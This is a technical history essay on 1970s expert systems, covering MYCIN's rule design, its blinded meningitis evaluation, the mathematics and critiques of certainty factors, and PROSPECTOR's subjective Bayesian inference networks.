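Some of MYCIN's questions came in an order that had no medical reason. The engine tried rules in numerical order, so it considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroid treatment (Rule 543) only because someone had entered Rule 535 first. A student who tried to learn from the order of the questions might mistake it for a deliberate strategy.

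The rules also left out causes. Rule 535 omitted the facts that alcoholics may inhale fluid from the mouth and throat, where pneumococci live, and that they have less resistance to infection. Another rule barred tetracycline for children under 8 but left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection is likely to kill the child.

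A program for ordinary cases may not need such reasons. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain their own rules, or did so slowly and tentatively, because the steps in between rarely change from patient to patient. Omitting those steps saved time, and MYCIN still gave good advice. But the omissions made the knowledge base hard to change. Anyone editing Rule 535 has to know which conditions are evidence and which are there for control, and Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to find this out.

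MYCIN's knowledge base was therefore less separate from its engine than its builders had claimed, because the rules contained part of the program's procedure, written as if it were medical knowledge. A few rules broke modularity more openly. One used a certain kind of skin lesion as evidence for *Pseudomonas*, but only if there was already some reason to suspect that organism. The engine had to try the ordinary rules before this one. Shortliffe warns that if several such rules succeeded in the same case, their order could affect the final CF.

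Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a redesign of MYCIN that began from the needs of teaching. NEOMYCIN stored the hierarchy of diseases explicitly and labelled the relations between findings and diseases, for instance as cause or subtype. It kept the diagnostic strategy in separate rules that mentioned no particular disease. One of these rules is to pursue the unusual causes of a hypothesis, if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled unusual and finds gram-negative rods among them. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for these, but the program first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, as a doctor would.

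This makes each medical rule easier to understand, since the rule no longer has to control the questions. It also gives experts more work, because they have to classify their knowledge as well as state it. Clancey (1993) later argued more modestly, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, that the reasons behind a rule help people see why someone wrote it and how to improve it, but do not prove it correct.

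### Ten cases of meningitis

The team's earlier test, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blinded comparison in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules selected ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

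Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that a computer had written any of them. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
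|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest share of acceptable ratings, 65 per cent, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the faculty specialists. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they tended to do this by prescribing more drugs. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

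The blinding makes this good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs about as well as specialists when both worked from the same summary, but it does not show that MYCIN was better. Its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, and the ratings were not independent, because all eight judges rated the same prescription in each case. The percentages also depend heavily on disagreement among the judges. In one case four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

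The judges rated drugs rather than diagnoses, so the trial did not test the CFs directly. A drug that covers several likely organisms can be a good choice even if the program ranks those organisms in the wrong order. The trial also did not test whether a busy doctor would enter the right information or whether patients would do better. Yu and colleagues recommended further studies in a clinical setting.

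### Why hospitals did not use MYCIN

The team never ran those planned studies of MYCIN on the wards. It stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978, partly because of funding. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, it could find money only for the computer science, and its medical collaborators were moving on.

The program was also inconvenient. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor had to type the answers, including laboratory results that were already on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN covered only a few kinds of infection, and it ran on expensive machines that most hospitals did not have. Most clinicians would rather have phoned a specialist. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's may not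 have needed or wanted the help.

The team first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn doctors about bad ones, using data from the hospital's pharmacy, clinical laboratory and bacteriology computers. MYCIN asked the doctor for the data instead, partly as a temporary way to avoid connecting the three machines.

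## MYCIN's certainty factors

One of MYCIN's rules treated gram-positive cocci in chains as evidence for streptococcus, and an expert gave it a weight of 0.7. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had also worked on DENDRAL, at first read this number as a conditional probability. The expert accepted that reading until they pointed out that it implied a 0.3 probability that the organism was something else. The expert protested that the findings were evidence for streptococcus and should not count as evidence against it, even to the degree of 0.3. *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975), the paper in which Shortliffe and Buchanan introduced certainty factors, discusses this objection.

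The expert's point about evidence is reasonable, and it is compatible with probability theory. Suppose streptococci make up 10 per cent of gram-positive cocci. The findings then lower the probability of "something else" from 0.9 to 0.3, so they are strong evidence against it, even though a 0.3 probability remains. But an expert who says 0.7 may mean either how probable the conclusion now is or how far the evidence has changed its probability. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted CFs to measure the change.

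Their other reasons for not using Bayes' theorem directly were practical. A full model needed too many probabilities, and the usual simplifying assumptions were often false. The 1975 paper concluded that the Bayesian approach becomes unworkable in any realistic system. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) gives de Dombal's abdominal pain program as a counter-example. The program used the simple form of the theorem with 55 findings and halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery, although de Dombal had picked his problem to suit the method.

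Patrick Suppes, a Stanford professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the two men to relate their numbers to probability. He also asked whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they answered that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow, rather than a model of either kind.

### Belief and disbelief

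The 1975 paper defines two measures for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*. The measure of belief, MB, applies when the evidence raises the probability of *h*, and the measure of disbelief, MD, applies when the evidence lowers it:

```
MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))     if e raises the probability, otherwise 0
MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h)           if e lowers the probability, otherwise 0

CF = MB − MD
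```

MB is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. In the first section's invented laboratory, seeing chains raised the probability of streptococcus from 0.10 to 0.67. The doubt was 0.90 and fell by 0.57, so the CF is 0.57/0.90, or 0.63. The CF of "not streptococcus" is −0.63. This answered the expert's objection, because the CFs of a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 0, whereas their probabilities add up to 1.

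As defined, CFs still depended on prior probabilities. In the second laboratory, where streptococci were rarer, the same finding raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.27, which gives a CF of only 0.25. A rule-writer who followed the definition would therefore need a different CF for each hospital.

In practice the experts did not follow the definition of a CF. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, reports that the team asked them questions such as how strongly they believed in the hypothesis given the evidence. The natural answer is a posterior probability. When a hypothesis has a very small prior, the CF and the posterior are nearly equal. MYCIN's team used this to defend ignoring priors, since each of many possible organisms starts out improbable. But MYCIN also used CFs for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior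 of at least 0.5. If evidence raises the probability of such an answer from 0.6 to 0.7, the CF should be 0.25, so an expert who replies "0.7" gives a value nearly three times too high.

Some CFs also reflected the danger of missing an organism. One rule suggested treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other bacteria that infect burns. *Pseudomonas* kills quickly and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule-writers gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it. Other CFs came from published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, and MYCIN used the same arithmetic for both kinds.

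### Four combining functions

During a consultation, MYCIN used the CFs on its rules and four functions for combining them:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Two rules support the same conclusion | MB = MB₁ + MB₂ × (1 − MB₁) |
| A rule has several conditions joined by AND | The lowest of their CFs |
| A condition offers alternatives joined by OR | The highest of their CFs |
| A rule's condition is itself uncertain | The rule's CF × the condition's CF, or 0 if the condition's CF is negative |

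The first function combined contrary rules in the same way, using MD in place of MB. MYCIN then subtracted the total MD from the total MB.

In Shortliffe and Buchanan's example, one rule supports a hypothesis with 0.3 and a second with 0.2. The first removes 30 per cent of the doubt and leaves 0.7. The second removes 20 per cent of that 0.7, so the total MB is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same total. If a third rule then counts against the hypothesis with 0.1, the CF is 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34.

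The last function weakens a rule when its conditions are doubtful. Suppose a doctor is sure that an organism is gram-positive and round but gives "grows in chains" a CF of only 0.6. The lowest CF is then 0.6, so the rule supports streptococcus with a CF of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the doctor also gave the round shape a CF of 0.8, the result would still be 0.42, because only the lowest CF counts.

In MYCIN, a condition failed if its certainty was 0.2 or lower, a threshold that was not part of the theory. Without it, slight evidence for a rule's first condition would have led the engine to investigate the others, perhaps asking the doctor more questions, even though the rule could hardly affect the conclusion. But the threshold also made a rule's contribution jump suddenly. With "grows in chains" at 0.21, the rule contributes 0.15, and at 0.20 it contributes nothing. The team discussed giving individual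 rules their own thresholds but never implemented the idea.

Jerry Wallis later used the threshold to prune lines of reasoning. If three rules in a chain have CFs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the chain can contribute a CF of at most 0.196, which is below the threshold, so his program did not look for evidence at the start of that chain. The program had to record how thoroughly it had searched for each fact, because a stronger chain might need the same one.

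### Nine rules against one

Subtracting MD from MB could let one contrary rule outweigh many favourable ones. Suppose eight or nine rules support a hypothesis with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8, giving a combined MB of about 0.999. One contrary rule with a CF of 0.8 then leaves 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, which is below the threshold, so MYCIN would treat the hypothesis as unsupported. More favourable rules could not change this, since MB can never exceed 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

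Bill van Melle, who built EMYCIN, therefore changed the function for evidence of opposite signs. From about 1977, the EMYCIN systems used:

```
combined CF = (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)
```

Here X and Y are the two CFs, one positive and one negative. The rule for combining CFs of the same sign did not change. For the nine rules against one, the new function gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. In the earlier example it gives 0.34 / 0.9, or 0.38, where the old function gave 0.34. Closely matched evidence still nearly cancels, so 0.55 and −0.5 combine to 0.1.

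The change also reduced what MYCIN had to store. The old function required separate MB and MD values for every hypothesis, because otherwise the result would depend on the order in which the rules fired. The new function needed only a running total for each hypothesis.

### Likelihood ratios on another scale

David Heckerman joined Stanford's AI programme in the early 1980s after six years of physics, where he had used probability all the time. In *Heckerthoughts* (2023), he recalls his surprise at being told at Stanford that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty and that measures such as certainty factors were better. He later showed that van Melle's function was a form of Bayes' theorem.

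His 1986 paper started from the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted CFs to have. For example, the order of the evidence should not matter, and a CF of 0 should leave belief unchanged. The original probability definition fails the first requirement if a program applies it to one piece of evidence after another. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, favourable evidence with a CF of 0.7 raises the probability to 0.82, and contrary evidence with a CF of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

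Heckerman proved that any measure with the required properties has to be a function of the likelihood ratio. Infinitely many functions qualify. One of them reproduces van Melle's rule exactly, as he explains in an encyclopedia article, *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 1992). Writing λ for the likelihood ratio:

```
CF = (λ − 1) / λ     if λ is 1 or more
CF = λ − 1           if λ is less than 1
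```

A few values show how the two scales correspond:

| CF | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

CFs can be combined by converting them to likelihood ratios, multiplying the ratios, and converting the product back to a CF. In Shortliffe and Buchanan's example, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 become 1.43, 1.25 and 0.9, and their product of 1.61 converts to a CF of 0.38. The nine favourable rules have a combined ratio of 1,000 and the contrary rule has a ratio of 0.2, so the product is 200, which converts to a CF of 0.995. The order-dependent example now has a single answer too, because ratios of 3.33 and 0.5 move the probability from 0.4 to 0.53 in either order.

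Under this reading, the CF does not depend on the prior. Chains had a likelihood ratio of 18 in both laboratories, so the CF is 0.94 in both. The reading also gives the team a definite question to ask experts. Heckerman suggests asking them to imagine that the hypothesis has a prior probability of one half and then to state its probability given the evidence. The odds corresponding to that probability equal the likelihood ratio.

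MYCIN's experts had not answered that question. If the 0.7 for streptococcus is a CF on Heckerman's scale, it multiplies the odds by 3.33, which raises a prior probability of 10 per cent to only 27 per cent. With the same prior, an expert who meant that 70 per cent of such organisms are streptococci should have given a CF of 0.95.

The function for chains of rules fits probability less well. A rule from E to H covers the case where E is true, but a program also needs a conclusion for when E is false, and MYCIN assumed that E being false has no bearing on H. In the laboratory example with invented figures, suppose that a blurred slide supports "grows in chains" with a CF of 0.6. Probability theory then gives streptococcus a CF of 0.54, and MYCIN's multiplication gives 0.57, which is close enough. But if the slide counts against chains with a CF of −0.6, streptococcus should get −0.53, since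 90 per cent of streptococci grow in chains, and MYCIN gives it 0. In 1986 Heckerman concluded that this function can have no probabilistic interpretation, though his encyclopedia article describes it as a close approximation.

A builder could write a second rule for organisms that do not grow in chains, but MYCIN's rule-writers seldom did this. Few of the program's CFs were negative, and the team attributed this to people's natural tendency to state evidence in a positive way.

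### When the less probable hypothesis wins

J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, had already examined the original model in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976). Adams derived the function for rules that agree from ordinary probability theory, although Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented it as part of an alternative to probability. The derivation showed that the function assumes two findings are independent among all patients. If the findings count for the disease, they must also be independent among patients without it. If they count against the disease, they must also be independent among patients who have it.

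The last assumption is very strong. Two good signs of a disease normally occur together in the general population because the disease causes both. Adams showed that the assumption severely limits the values MB can take. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11, and one finding has an MB of 0.7, which raises the probability eightfold to 8 in 11. A second finding that is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, multiplies the probability again. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, this second factor can be at most 11/8, which limits the second finding's MB to about 0.04. MYCIN's rule-writers chose each CF without any such limit and could not have known when they were exceeding one.

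He also objected to ranking hypotheses by their CFs. His example has two hypotheses and one body of evidence that favours both:

| | Prior probability | Posterior probability | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The second hypothesis has the higher CF although it is still the less probable of the two. Heckerman's scale also ranks it higher, giving the two hypotheses 0.56 and 0.94. Any measure of change in belief will do the same when the priors differ. A program that ranks by CF therefore favours the diagnosis most strengthened by the evidence, and may pass over a common one that needed little further support. Adams notes that the problem disappears if all the priors are equal.

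MYCIN's functions for AND and OR could also give wrong results. AND took the lowest CF of the statements it joined, and OR took the highest. In the previous section's example, an organism was a streptococcus with a CF of 0.7 and a staphylococcus with a CF of 0.3. AND gives 0.3 to the statement that it is both, although no organism can be. The statement that it is one or the other gets only 0.7 from OR, though it must be more probable than either alone. Adams doubted that MYCIN made much use of these functions for combining hypotheses. MYCIN did use the lowest CF every time it tested a rule with several conditions, but those conditions could usually be true together.

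Van der Gaag (1988) re-examined the functions in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* and also found that some were consistent with the original definitions and others were not.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Heckerman's reinterpretation still requires findings to be conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. His encyclopedia article illustrates the double counting of related findings with an example from Max Henrion about the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper journalists all report that thousands have died. If each report has a CF of 0.5, the combined CF is 0.875. If all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add almost no evidence, but the combined CF is still 0.875.

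Shortliffe and Buchanan found the same weakness in their own tests. They made up data on simulated patients, complete enough to calculate each CF from its probability definition, and compared these values with the results of the combining functions. The two usually agreed fairly well. The gap widened as the program combined more pieces of evidence, and the errors were worst when the pieces were strongly related to one another given the hypothesis. Shortliffe and Buchanan admitted that they had not escaped the main difficulty of using Bayes' theorem, and told rule-writers to put dependent findings in a single rule.

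Under this advice, the CF of a conclusion depends partly on how the rule-writer divides knowledge into rules. Suppose any of three findings, A, B or C, supports a diagnosis D with a CF of 0.4, and a patient has all three. A single rule, "IF A or B or C THEN D", gives 0.4, because it takes the highest CF among the alternatives. Three separate rules give 0.78. MYCIN's notation did not allow OR as the main connective of a rule, so the team encouraged people to write three. Carli Scott, one of the programmers, pointed out that a rule-writer could get round the restriction by putting the OR inside an AND as its only member. A CF of 0.4 may be about right if A, B and C are signs of the same underlying fault, while 0.78 is right if they are independent.

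With more than two possible diagnoses, the assumption fails even when the findings are independent within each one. For example, there might be three equally common organisms and two laboratory tests that are independent for each organism. Organism A is positive on each test 50 per cent of the time, B 90 per cent and C 10 per cent. B and C together average 50 per cent, the same as A, so a positive result on either test has a CF of 0 for A. MYCIN would combine the two zeros into zero. But because B is usually positive on both tests, 41 per cent of the organisms other than A are positive on both, compared with 25 per cent of A. Two positive results should therefore lower the probability of A from 33 to 23 per cent.

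Simple use of Bayes' theorem gets this case right because it calculates separate figures for B and C. The CF model was designed to avoid the assumptions of simple Bayes, but in this respect it requires more. Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, tested both sets of assumptions in Pathfinder, a large program for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Simple Bayes performed better than the method that also assumed independence given the negation of each diagnosis.

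### The dispute over small CFs

MYCIN's builders argued about much of this among themselves. Early in 1976 Victor Yu, a physician on the project, was writing the meningitis rules. Many of them dealt with weak clues from the patient's history, and he gave those rules CFs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Each CF was below the threshold on its own, but he expected several together to exceed it.

Clancey and Buchanan objected that these distinctions were too fine. Clancey had found that changing a CF by as much as 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded, as long as it stayed above the threshold. But tiny changes mattered below the threshold. Two rules with CFs of 0.10 combine to 0.19, and MYCIN disregards the conclusion. Raising one of them to 0.15 brings the total to 0.235, which is enough. Clancey worried that someone who adjusted a small CF to get the right total would be fitting it to the other rules,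 so it would no longer be an independent piece of knowledge. Buchanan also expected the team to replace the combining function soon and did not want Yu to depend on it.

Jan Aikins, another member of the team, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system. She also feared that precise definitions of CFs would invite experts elsewhere to disagree with them. Yu replied that disagreement was an advantage, since lives were at stake and other doctors ought to be able to criticise the rules. He had fixed reference points for how strong the evidence must be for each CF. According to Scott, when Yu disliked the program's advice, he looked for missing information rather than altering CFs. Yu answered the complaint that all this took time away from adding medical knowledge by citing the passage in the Gospel of Matthew about the house built on sand.

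A few days later Clancey wrote a memo that changed the subject from small CFs to rules in general. He had invented three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three apply, the original function gives −0.71. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5, because clouds and even a slight chance of rain in the forecast mean much more in a Californian summer than in winter. Van Melle's revised function gives −0.88, which is further off, so a better formula for opposing evidence does not fix the problem. Each of the three CFs is reasonable on its own, but the weight of the clouds depends on the season, and no CF on a separate rule about clouds can express this.

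Clancey wrote that he had assumed for too long that a rule was modular because it looked like a discrete object. He admitted that he had read about the independence requirement in Shortliffe's thesis and in a memo of January 1976 without appreciating it. He now thought that Yu's small rules might be safer than the larger ones, since a clue that an expert rates at 0.05 probably contributes little even in combination with others. To fix the umbrella rules, he proposed writing new ones for the combinations, such as "summer, with clouds and a forecast of rain". Yu had separated his clues to cover many subtle clinical situations, and Clancey acknowledged that covering the combinations could require far more rules.

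### Rounding off the numbers

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact CFs mattered. They reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation with every rule's CF rounded to a coarser scale. MYCIN's own scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, and they tried scales with ten, five, four, three and two steps.

| Steps | CFs available | Cases with the same organisms | Cases with different organisms | Cases with different treatment |
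|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 … 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also counted in the column before it. Even when the program could express only "no evidence", "half" and "certain", its list of organisms changed in nine cases, but it recommended the same drugs in seven of the ten.

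In the argument of 1976, Yu had insisted that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their CFs. A scale with five steps rounds his 0.05 down to 0, yet this scale changed no treatment. At least in these ten cases, his fine distinctions seem to have mattered little for choosing drugs.

Rounding is a mild test, however, because it raises some CFs and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel. Counting related findings twice always errs in the same direction. Clancey and Cooper also left the combining functions unchanged, so their experiment shows that MYCIN did not need accurate CFs, but not that it combined them correctly.

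### Why MYCIN gave good advice anyway

MYCIN rarely relied heavily on its arithmetic. Its chains of reasoning were short, and the conditions of a rule often had a CF of 1, so multiplication had few chances to introduce errors. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so MYCIN needed the function for combining rules on only a few key questions, such as the identity of the organism.

Errors on those questions were often harmless, because one antibiotic can act against many organisms. MYCIN also kept a list of leading candidates, cut off at the largest gap in the CFs, so Adams's reversed ranking would matter only if it pushed an organism off the list. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* accepts that if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt the model. Heckerman concluded more broadly that a detailed treatment of uncertainty may not have been critical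 to the program's success.

These explanations concern infectious disease and may not apply to other uses of the same functions. Adams warned in 1976 that the model would not do as well in many other fields. While considering CFs for HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted sonar signals, Mitch Model noticed a problem with how quickly weak evidence accumulates. Ten rules with a CF of 0.2 combine to 0.89, and twenty to 0.99. MYCIN seldom had so many rules for one conclusion. Its team thought programs that did might need damping, but never added it. Builders nevertheless adopted CFs widely in EMYCIN and similar tools, and van der Gaag attributes much of this popularity to how easy they were to compute.

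In a memo of January 1976, Shortliffe set out five alternatives to the certainty-factor model and argued for one that used a prior probability for each hypothesis as well as the CFs on the rules. Some of his colleagues preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule, even if that made the method less sound in theory. The team never implemented Shortliffe's proposal, partly for lack of time but largely because MYCIN was already performing well. The proposal resembled the method that a group at the research institute SRI was developing for PROSPECTOR at about the same time.

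## PROSPECTOR: Bayesian odds in a network of rules

PROSPECTOR helped geologists judge whether a site was worth drilling. They described the rocks, and it reported how well the site matched its models of particular types of ore deposit. Its rules were much like MYCIN's, but each statement had a prior probability, and each uncertain rule had two likelihood ratios instead of one certainty factor.

Nilsson (2010), who worked on the program at SRI, recalls that the group wanted to try expert systems outside medicine. It first considered pest control on farms, but nobody funded its proposals. Peter Hart and Richard Duda then turned to metal ores. Charles Park, a former dean of Stanford's School of Earth Sciences, helped them write rules for lead and zinc deposits. Marco Einaudi, another Stanford geologist, contributed more rules, and the US Geological Survey paid for the work.

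### Assertions and the links between them

The basic unit in PROSPECTOR is an assertion about the site, such as "sulphides are present". The program stores each assertion as a small piece of semantic network, along with its current probability. Rules link the assertions. In one rule that Nilsson gives, rocks with crystal-shaped cavities suggest sulphides, so a geologist who reports the cavities raises the probability of sulphides. That helps to satisfy the first section's rule about barite, whose conclusion is a massive sulphide deposit. When the conclusions of some rules are the conditions of others, the rules form an inference network. Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978), in *PROSPECTOR*, describe each ore deposit model as a network of this kind.

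Three types of relation can join assertions. Logical relations build one assertion out of others with AND, OR and NOT. Plausible relations are the uncertain rules, where evidence makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Contextual relations prevent the program from considering an assertion until it has established another one. For instance, it makes no sense to ask how large the crystals in an intrusion are before there is reason to think the site has an intrusion. PROSPECTOR had a separate notation for these conditions, whereas MYCIN's rules mixed them with the evidence, which made Clancey's Rule 535 so hard to edit.

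Unlike MYCIN's users, a geologist could volunteer information at any time. Nilsson traces this feature to the influence of INTERNIST-1. The program then worked out which further fact would most change the probability of the hypothesis under study, and asked about it.

PROSPECTOR took answers and reported conclusions on a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 stood for the prior probability. A score was five times the certainty factor as Shortliffe and Buchanan had first defined it, but PROSPECTOR used scores only to communicate with people. It calculated with probabilities and odds.

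### LS and LN

Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, set out the arithmetic. They accepted that the numbers would have to come from experts' judgement, because adequate statistical samples did not exist. For each plausible rule from evidence E to hypothesis H, the expert supplies two numbers:

```
LS = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)
LN = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)
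```

The program multiplies the odds of H by LS if E is present and by LN if E is absent. LS stands for logical sufficiency and LN for logical necessity, since a very large LS makes E almost sufficient for H, and an LN near 0 makes E almost necessary.

In the invented laboratory from the first section, growth in chains has an LS of 18 as evidence for streptococcus. Its LN is 0.10/0.95, or 0.105, so finding no chains lowers the probability of streptococcus from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. MYCIN had no counterpart to LN, so it in effect treated LN as 1 for every rule.

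### From shattered rock to a copper deposit

Duda, Gaschnig and Hart work through a longer example in *Model Design in the Prospector Consultant System for Mineral Exploration* (1979). It concerns porphyry copper deposits, which form around bodies of magma that solidified at shallow depth. A geologist reports that the site has intrusive breccias, rocks that magma shattered as it forced its way in. This one report affects three assertions in turn:

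| Assertion | Prior probability | LS on the link from the line above | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The igneous rocks have suggestive shapes | 0.03 | 20 (from the breccias) | 0.382 |
| The igneous rocks solidified at shallow depth | 0.01 | 300 | 0.524 |
| Erosion has reached a favourable level | 0.005 | 200 | 0.343 |

The calculation for the rock shapes is simple because the geologist is certain of the breccias. The prior odds are 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 0.62, or a probability of 0.382.

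But the shapes are still uncertain, so the program can't multiply the odds of a shallow origin by the full 300. The probability of suggestive shapes has risen by 0.352 out of a possible 0.97, which is 36 per cent of the way from the prior to certainty. The program therefore moves the multiplier 36 per cent of the way from 1 (no effect) to 300, which gives about 109. This raises the odds of a shallow origin from the prior 0.0101 to 1.1, a probability of 0.525 (the paper prints 0.524).

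That is 52 per cent of the way from 0.01 to certainty, so the multiplier for erosion is 52 per cent of the way from 1 to 200, or about 104. The resulting probability is 0.344, compared with 0.343 in the paper, which is a score of 1.7 on the scale from −5 to 5. One observation has raised the probability of the favourable level of erosion from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3.

### Experts' numbers contradict one another

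The middle link in this chain can't be correct as it stands. At a site with suggestive rock shapes, an LS of 300 raises the probability of a shallow origin from the prior of 0.01 to 0.75. The model's prior for such shapes is 0.03, so at least 0.75 × 0.03, or 2.3 per cent, of all sites must have igneous rocks of shallow origin. But the model's prior for that is 1 per cent. With these two priors, the LS can't be higher than 49.5.

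The prior of H, the LS and the LN together determine the prior of E, so even a careful expert who estimates all four separately will almost certainly give inconsistent values. In *INFERNO*, Quinlan (1982) considers this kind of inconsistency almost inevitable in PROSPECTOR and in AL/X, a similar system used, among other things, to diagnose faults on oil rigs.

The contradiction causes trouble as soon as evidence is uncertain. If the report about E affects H only through E, probability theory gives

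new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × (1 − new P(E))

If a geologist knows nothing about the rock shapes, their probability stays at 0.03. The middle link has an LN of 1, which leaves P(H | not E) at 0.01. The formula then gives 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.97, or about 0.032. Answering "I don't know" therefore roughly triples the probability of a shallow origin. In a network with dozens of links, a geologist could get a promising report without answering any questions.

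Duda and colleagues prevented this by fixing three points for each rule:

| State of E | Probability of E | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | P(H given not E) |
| Unknown | its prior | its prior |
| Present | 1 | P(H given E) |

The program interpolates linearly between these points. An answer of "unknown" now changes nothing, whatever numbers the expert gave. If the numbers are consistent, all three points lie on one line and the method gives the exact answer. Quinlan describes the interpolation as "a way of living with inconsistency", which is fair, because the program never reports the contradiction.

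The result also depends on which quantity the program interpolates. Duda and colleagues discussed several schemes, and Quinlan thought that choosing among them was a matter of taste, with unclear effects on chains of rules. In the breccia example, the choice has a large effect. The published figures fit a scheme that interpolates the multiplier. If the program interpolates the probability of H instead, as in the table above, then with the same numbers from the expert, a shallow origin gets 0.28 rather than 0.52, and a favourable level of erosion gets 0.14 rather than 0.34.

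### An LS of 300 beside an LN of 1

The pairing on the middle link is also inconsistent. If E is more probable when H is true, the absence of E must be less probable when H is true, so an LS above 1 requires an LN below 1. Strictly, an LS of 300 with an LN of 1 is possible only for evidence that never occurs.

Geologists had an understandable reason for such pairs. A rare clue can be exciting when it turns up, while its absence hardly discourages anyone. How nearly right they are depends on how often the clue appears at sites where the hypothesis is true. For an LS of 300:

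| P(E given H) | LN that follows | A hypothesis at 0.50 should fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Setting LN to 1 is nearly harmless in the top row, where even good sites usually lack the clue. In the bottom row it is a serious error, because the geologist has looked for and not found a clue that good sites almost always have. The error is hard to notice at the start of a consultation. A hypothesis at 0.01 stays there when it should fall to 0.001, but it looks unlikely either way. The error becomes visible only after other evidence has made the hypothesis plausible.

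### Lowest, highest and multiplied

PROSPECTOR gave a set of statements joined by AND the lowest of their probabilities, and a set joined by OR the highest, as MYCIN did with certainty factors. Both formulas come from fuzzy set theory.

Quinlan objects that one of these choices gives the highest possible probability and the other gives the lowest. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the program uses 0.5. The probability of at least one can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the program again uses 0.5. If A and B are independent, the correct values are 0.25 and 0.75.

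Taking the lowest value also ignores evidence. Suppose an assertion requires three conditions, with prior probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1. If the conditions are independent, confirming the last two makes the combination a hundred times more probable, but the program's figure stays at 0.01.

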